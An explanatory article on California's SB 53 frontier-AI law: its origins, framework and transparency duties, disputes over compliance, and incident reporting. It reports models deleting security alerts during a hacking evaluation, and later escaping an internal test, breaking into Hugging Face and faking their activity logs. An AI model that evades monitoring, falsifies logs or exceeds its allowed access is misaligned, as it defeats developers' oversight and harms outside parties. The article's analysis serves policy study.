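# California's SB 53: the duty to publish a frontier AI safety framework and follow it

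## From the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most powerful AI models and the catastrophes they might cause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

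Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that one incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no safety standard, so the developer decides which tests to run and how much risk is too much.

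### Rules that a firm writes for itself

SB 53 is a publish-and-follow mandate, a law that requires a firm to write and publish its own safety rules and penalizes it for breaking them. The theory behind such laws is "enforced self-regulation", which the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1982 as a way to control corporate crime and developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Government rules fit individual firms badly and become outdated, but if codes are purely voluntary, nobody can punish a firm that ignores its own. Braithwaite therefore wanted firms to write the rules and the state to enforce them.

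In that model, an agency reviews the firm's rules and either approves them or sends them back as too weak. The firm then runs its own compliance unit, the agency checks on the unit, and breaking an approved rule is an offence. The approval step matters because Braithwaite expected some firms to write rules that helped them evade the law's purpose.

Under SB 53, a framework takes effect without any agency's approval, and no agency can send it back for being too weak. A developer that commits to little in its framework is therefore less likely to breach it.

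### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required much more. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried it through the Legislature in 2024. The version both houses passed that August, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, along with some large fine-tuned versions of them.

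Before training a model, SB 1047 would have required its developer to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

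Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, would have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

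SB 1047 already required developers to publish a safety protocol and follow it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, put senior staff in charge of implementing the protocol as written, and state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had met them. No agency approved the protocol, but the bill's duty of reasonable care partly made up for that. The protocol had to set out protections that would, if they succeeded, satisfy this duty. In judging whether they had met it, a court could consider the protocol's quality, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could follow a poor protocol exactly and still lose. SB 53 kept the duty to publish and follow a protocol but dropped the reasonable care standard behind it,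 which accounts for much of the difference between the two bills.

Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Part of the industry's case appears in a 2025 letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups restated their position on SB 1047 while objecting to SB 53. The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July. The groups argued that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, so a threshold based on size covers large models that do nothing alarming and misses small ones that might. They also argued that a developer should not be responsible for what unaffiliated companies do when they modify its model. SB 1047 had extended many duties to modified copies.

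Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his central objection was that it regulated models by size. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system runs in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

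In his veto message, Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences, and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress. The message contains no objection to making a company publish its protocol and follow it, so a later bill could include that part of SB 1047. His complaint about size is harder to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test.

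In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had attacked the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the text. He also made more or less the argument for SB 53. The large AI companies had made admirable safety commitments, he wrote, but nobody could enforce them, and the veto left those companies under no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

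### The Working Group's report

After the veto, Newsom asked three people to work out what a better-grounded policy would look like: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models issued a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) endorses no bill but offers eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". Under this approach, policy should draw on developers' expertise and disclosures because they know more about their models than anyone else, but outsiders need the means to check those disclosures because developers also have financial interests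 and blind spots.

Most of the support for this comes from the history of other industries.

- **Tobacco.** Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid to keep the public in doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, put one mild line of warning on the packet. It took decades of lawsuits to bring the evidence out, and the settlement of 1998 cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.
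- **Energy.** ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, and the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think that independent assessment could have given policymakers sounder evidence in time to use it.
- **The internet.** Its designers built the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day, yet the underlying weaknesses persisted because so much already depended on the design.

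The report adds that AI companies need not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and it mentions cases that turned out better, such as seat belts and building codes. The three main histories are decent evidence that firms withhold bad news and that early choices are hard to undo. They are weaker evidence that early disclosure rules would help, since in none of them did a government require disclosure early on and see it work.

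Three recommendations mattered for SB 53. Developers should disclose the risks they find, the measures they take, and how the two relate. Outside evaluators should have legal protection for testing models, because they are numerous, are more varied than a company's own staff, and have no commercial ties to it. A system for reporting harmful incidents should require developers to report and let users do so voluntarily.

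Bommasani and colleagues noted that many whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, and that a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. They suggested wider protection for reports made in good faith. Requiring companies to publish a safety policy and follow it also narrows this gap, because departing from the policy becomes a legal violation that an employee can report.

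The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is more cautious about thresholds than either SB 1047 or SB 53. It recommends using training compute, if at all, only as an easy initial filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. It warns against generic tests of company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with a very influential model, and recommends that the state be able to revise or replace its thresholds.

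### What the Legislature added and cut

SB 53 began as a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the report, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that made it a disclosure bill (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove from a federal bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

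The July text required every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol "in specific detail", to issue a transparency report with each new model, and to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it was using internally. It had no revenue test or audit requirement, and it left the penalty amount blank. On 16 July, with Wiener's agreement, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, set a scale of fines, and added annual outside audits from 2030. The committee compared self-assessment by developers to students grading their own exams. The 2030 start date gave the young auditing industry four years to grow.

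The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol, and identified any passages too unclear to assess compliance. The second duty addressed a weakness of publish-and-follow mandates, since the easiest way for a developer to avoid breaching its protocol is to write it vaguely.

The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. Amendments of 5 September removed it, along with much else, to meet opponents' concerns. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes. The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The Attorney General could no longer adjust by regulation who counts as a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology would recommend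 changes to the Legislature each year from 2027. The whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors. The July text would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal-use risk on their websites, but they now send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). The amendments also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident and excused false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

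| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 as the committee amended it, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Publish and follow own safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duties of substance | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | None; disclose whether a shutdown is possible | None |
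| Outside audits | Annual, from 2026 | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Attorney General, 72 hours | Attorney General, 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if danger is imminent | OES, 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for a repeat | $1 million; $10 million for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
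| Who can change the coverage | Government Operations Agency, with its Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | The Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

Some of the changes went against the developers. The July text required a company to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. The September text added "comply with", listed a company's failure to follow its own framework as a ground for a penalty, and required a yearly review of the framework.

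The maximum fine fell from $10 million in the July version to $1 million in the final text, but the $10 million maximum had applied only to a company that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. For a first violation of that gravity, the July limit was already $1 million. An unknowing and harmless violation, such as a late report, carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by correcting the violation within 30 days. The final text applies the $1 million ceiling to every kind of violation, scales fines to severity, and has no grace period.

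The "verify" half of the Working Group's motto was weakened most in the final text. A large developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it can report that it barely used any. The rest of the checking depends on public documents, incident reports and employees who speak up.

### Who supported and opposed the result

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The September list of supporters includes AI safety organizations, labour unions, Common Sense Media, the University of California and one frontier developer, Anthropic. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure where the previous year's effort had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates". It would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that SB 53 would formalize what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did,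 and that without such a law competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If Anthropic was right about existing practice, the law would change little at first, and its value would lie in making it harder for developers to cut back later.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. The Chamber of Progress had argued in July that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that the burden could push AI development out of California. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. They acknowledged the September changes, but objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They again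 objected to the use of company size, this time citing the Working Group's warning, and on that point they read the report more accurately than the committee did. The committee had defended its revenue test as a way to spare start-ups, which is a reasonable aim, but the report advised against that kind of threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

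The Legislature passed SB 53 that September with votes from both parties. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* stressed that it created no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. The release also contrasted the bill with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. SB 53 asks for less detail but requires companies to publish it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

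## Writing, publishing and following a framework

### Which developers the law covers

A developer first has to work out whether SB 53 covers it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the developer's model must be a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data, general-purpose output and the capacity to adapt to many different tasks. A model that can only forecast the weather falls outside the law, however large it is. Operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification all count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations.

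Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26, so this is a frontier model. If the company planned from the start to use that much computing power, it became a frontier developer the day training began.

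A frontier developer's duties under SB 53 depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each release, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large developers must also write and follow a framework, publish a longer transparency report, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Affiliates include parent and sister companies, so a small laboratory inside a high-revenue conglomerate counts as large. A start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 takes on the additional duties in January 2027.

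The text is less clear about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. The computing total includes modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which might mean that the second company must count the first one's computing operations as well as its own. Outsiders will also struggle to check whether a model meets the threshold, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. The Department of Technology reviews these definitions each year and must consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a company.

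### What a framework has to describe

A framework deals only with catastrophic risk, which the statute limits to three kinds of incident. A model might give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would not count. The statute also excludes harm from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in a company's share price.

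The framework must cover ten matters, which fall into four groups:

- Judging a model and deciding what to do with it: the thresholds at which its capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the review of both before the developer releases the model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations.
- Keeping control inside the company: the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.
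- Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
- Maintaining the framework: how it incorporates national, international and industry standards, when the developer updates it, and which internal governance practices make sure that staff carry it out.

The developer must describe how it "approaches" each matter. For example, it must state how it defines and tests thresholds, but it can set them as high as it likes and need not promise to hold back a model that crosses them. The Legislature's findings at the start of the act mention developers "taking due care", but no later section makes this a duty. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found that more than a year after SB 53 was signed, California still had no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

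No agency approves the framework in advance, so how much the duty to follow it restricts a company depends on the wording the company chooses. A promise not to release a model that scores above a certain level on a certain test is much stricter than a promise to consider a range of evidence, which hardly restricts the company at all.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not forbid changes that weaken the framework, and it sets no standard for the justification. The 30 days seem to run from the change, so a company could revise a rule and release a model under it while the public still has only the old version.

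### Transparency reports and the rule against false statements

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can include all of this in a system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a model. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as a release.

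Each developer defines in its own framework when a modification is "substantial", and much depends on that definition. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes a case from February 2026. Google had updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the group that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days before its documentation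 appeared, although SB 53 requires the report at release.

Developers may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, which means an investigator could ask for it later.

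The statute also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. There is an exception for claims that a developer makes in good faith, provided they are also reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework by honest mistake.

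### Comparing a promise with a release: GPT-5.3-Codex

An outsider can check compliance by comparing a specific promise in a framework with what the company published about a release that the promise covers. The Midas Project did this within a week of OpenAI launching GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group alleged OpenAI had broken a commitment that SB 53 had made binding.

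The promise is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI tracks three categories of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and rates models in each against High and Critical thresholds. It also lists "research categories" that it considers less well understood. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. The response listed for this category is to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" for every model that reaches High or Critical in at least one tracked category. The report would explain how the model itself, rather than a malicious user, could cause severe harm, what protects against this, how well the protections work, and how much risk remains.

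OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, which OpenAI had not done with any earlier model. OpenAI was not certain the model deserved the rating but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three hacking evaluations. In one, which required breaking into simulated networks, the model succeeded in 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.

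The system card describes OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users at length. OpenAI says in it that the company monitors its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and concedes that this would not be adequate for a misalignment safeguards report on internal deployment. The card includes no such report. OpenAI argues that its framework did not require one, but on a literal reading of the promise, leaving it out is a breach.

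OpenAI replied in the same document that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance", citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

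The literal reading of the framework is stronger than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's has some support in the text. The disputed sentence is in the entry for long-range autonomy, under the column heading "Potential response", and the framework describes the research categories as too immature for the full treatment. But the entry for models that undermine safeguards calls for protection against "the discovered capability", so OpenAI knew how to make a response depend on finding the capability. The response in the autonomy entry depends only on a High rating. An appendix also lists a lack of autonomous capability as an argument a company can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment risk. Under that scheme, evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy belonged in a safeguards report and was not a reason to skip one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also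 found the wording unambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI acknowledges it has no robust way to measure. The other evidence in the system card is mixed and does not settle whether the model could have carried out a cyberattack by itself. OpenAI interpreted the simulated-network results as a sign of better long-horizon autonomy. In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file, used it to reach the security monitoring system, and deleted the alerts it had set off. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test run by the security company Irregular. The evaluator Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception but a stronger ability to sabotage.

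If OpenAI misread its own framework, its public claim to be in compliance was false. The good-faith exception to the ban on false statements might still cover that claim if OpenAI showed that its reading was honest and reasonable, but it would not excuse the missing safeguards report. According to Nolan, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewording the sentence before the launch. SB 53 would then have required only that it publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI was open about its reading, and the critics relied heavily on its system card. A less forthcoming company might have given them nothing to compare. The advocacy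 group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance.

### How specific the frameworks are

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published safety frameworks before the law took effect. The frameworks differ a good deal in how much an outsider can test.

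| Developer and document | A commitment or rule | Where the developer's judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test | xAI decided that the rule did not apply to a coding model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A misalignment safeguards report for a model rated High | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
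| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | New evaluations after "a material increase in performance" | Google decides whether an increase is material |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Tiers for rating a model's capabilities | The tiers trigger no binding mitigations, according to Gallagher |

xAI's rule is the only one of these with a number in it, and it produced the plainest conflict. The company published the rule in August 2025 and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent on the same test. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released the coding model, so there was no violation, but any company drafting a framework now can see the risk of including a number.

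OpenAI's framework also has a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards without rewriting the document. If a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the first condition. A company that uses such a clause is arguably following its framework, so it might not have to justify the change under the 30-day rule.

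### Anthropic's pause commitment

A duty to keep promises may achieve little if companies can write vague ones or drop those that become inconvenient. Anthropic's case is a good test of this objection because Gallagher regards its Responsible Scaling Policy as the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made. Since 2023, the policy had committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a certain capability level before the matching safeguards were ready.

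Anthropic announced in December 2025 that the Frontier Compliance Framework would be its framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner". A new version of the voluntary policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does, however, provide for risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap.

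In the December announcement, Anthropic had written that SB 53 ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". When it dropped the pause, it published the new policy, and senior staff explained the decision in public. SB 53 did not require this openness, because the pause was in a document that Anthropic had kept outside the law's scope. Anthropic owed the state no justification for the change and had broken no binding promise. Had the pause been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The objection therefore holds and is stronger than usually stated, because a company can not only weaken its binding rules but also keep its most demanding promises out of them from the start.

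Anthropic's reasons have some merit, though. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a commercially ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, if he is right about the pressure, legal penalties would presumably increase it, and stricter promises might lead to less honest assessments. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex rested on a declaration of this kind, that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

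Gallagher would like to take the drafting away from the companies and adopt something similar to American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's opposing view that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to settle on the best standards.

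### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way of gathering evidence. Policymakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early, and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, which legislators can then build on. The report presents the law as a "critical first step" and says that further steps should follow.

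The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits this argument fairly well. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, anyone drafting a stricter one now knows that a leading developer could not reliably measure long-range autonomy and had written a safety commitment it later called ambiguous. Later in 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after its models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Under SB 53, OpenAI must publish and explain any material change to its framework.

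Anthropic's two documents fit the argument less well, because legislators learn little from its thin framework and Anthropic can stop publishing its more informative policy whenever it likes. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. SB 53 does not expressly let any agency set that level, so unless companies volunteer more detail, the decision will probably fall to the Legislature, or to a court deciding whether a vague document meets the statute.

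Several people involved in the Carnegie report have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome, according to its list of contributors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 Working Group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the report but not an author, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, an author, has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

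## Reporting critical safety incidents to the state

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not every serious event counts as one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

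### What counts as a critical safety incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, gives the definition in section 22757.11(d). Any of four things qualifies:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
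- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A theft of model weights or a loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person. Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to reach the much larger scale in that term's definition. Only the deception category can cover a near miss, because the others all require harm.

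The July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to report any theft or unauthorized modification of model weights that could lead to safety risks, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and the amendments of 5 September limited this to cases of injury or death. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the change as narrowing certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

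This change left out weight thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that anyone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. The harm would therefore tend to come some time after the theft. Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights in March and uses them in October for an attack that injures someone. The developer does not have to report the theft in March, when a warning would be most useful. Its duty to report begins in October at the earliest, and only if it learns that its model was used in the attack.

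### Deadlines and contents

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In the committee's example, a company that finds its model has helped someone develop a biological weapon would alert law enforcement first and still have to report to OES within the 15 days. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company that barely monitors its models may never have to report anything.

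The report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a brief plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute does not require the developer to state the cause or the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat. A developer may amend its report if it learns more later, and may voluntarily report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

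Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page of the unit that runs the reporting portal, invites confidential submissions from developers and the public. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider also has to explain why the event qualifies, which is hard when the evidence of deception or lost control is in the company's own logs.

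Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot get them through a records request. OES or the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027, OES must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. When the law passed, the San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies above both the computing and revenue thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. With so few companies, OES may have to keep its yearly report vague to stop readers from guessing which one an incident involved.

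OES can also accept federal rules in place of the state's if they are at least as strict and are intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that opts for such a rule complies with SB 53's reporting section as long as it follows the rule, and violates California law if it doesn't. In 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom for a broader policy under which compliance with federal or international frameworks would satisfy state regulation generally.

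### Confidential summaries of internal-use risk

Large frontier developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives OES in writing.

The committee wanted these summaries because the most serious risks may appear well before release, and transparency reports cover only released models. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No transparency report would have covered it, so a summary to OES was the only routine way for the state to learn about its risks.

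OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are also exempt from public records requests. The reporting section gives OES no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary. A developer that makes no assessments has no summaries to send, though it may then be breaking its own framework, which must describe how it assesses internal use.

### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face incident

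Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. They had been taking an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody has reported one. Nobody has reported harm on a catastrophic scale either. That leaves the deception category, and each part of its definition needs checking separately.

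The models clearly subverted OpenAI's controls, since they escaped a test environment the company had built to contain them. It is less clear that they used deception to do it, because a model can escape without misleading anyone. However, Mission Local, citing an independent report by the AI research nonprofit METR, writes that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers rely on logs to see what their models have done, so faking them is a fairly natural example of a deceptive technique against monitoring.

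OpenAI could argue that the agents were not trying to deceive it. By its account, they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and any false entries may have been a by-product. This argument's strength depends on whether "to subvert" refers to what a model is trying to do or only to what its deception achieves. The statute does not specify which, and a model's purpose is hard to prove either way. Deceiving Hugging Face would not count, because the deception must be directed at the developer.

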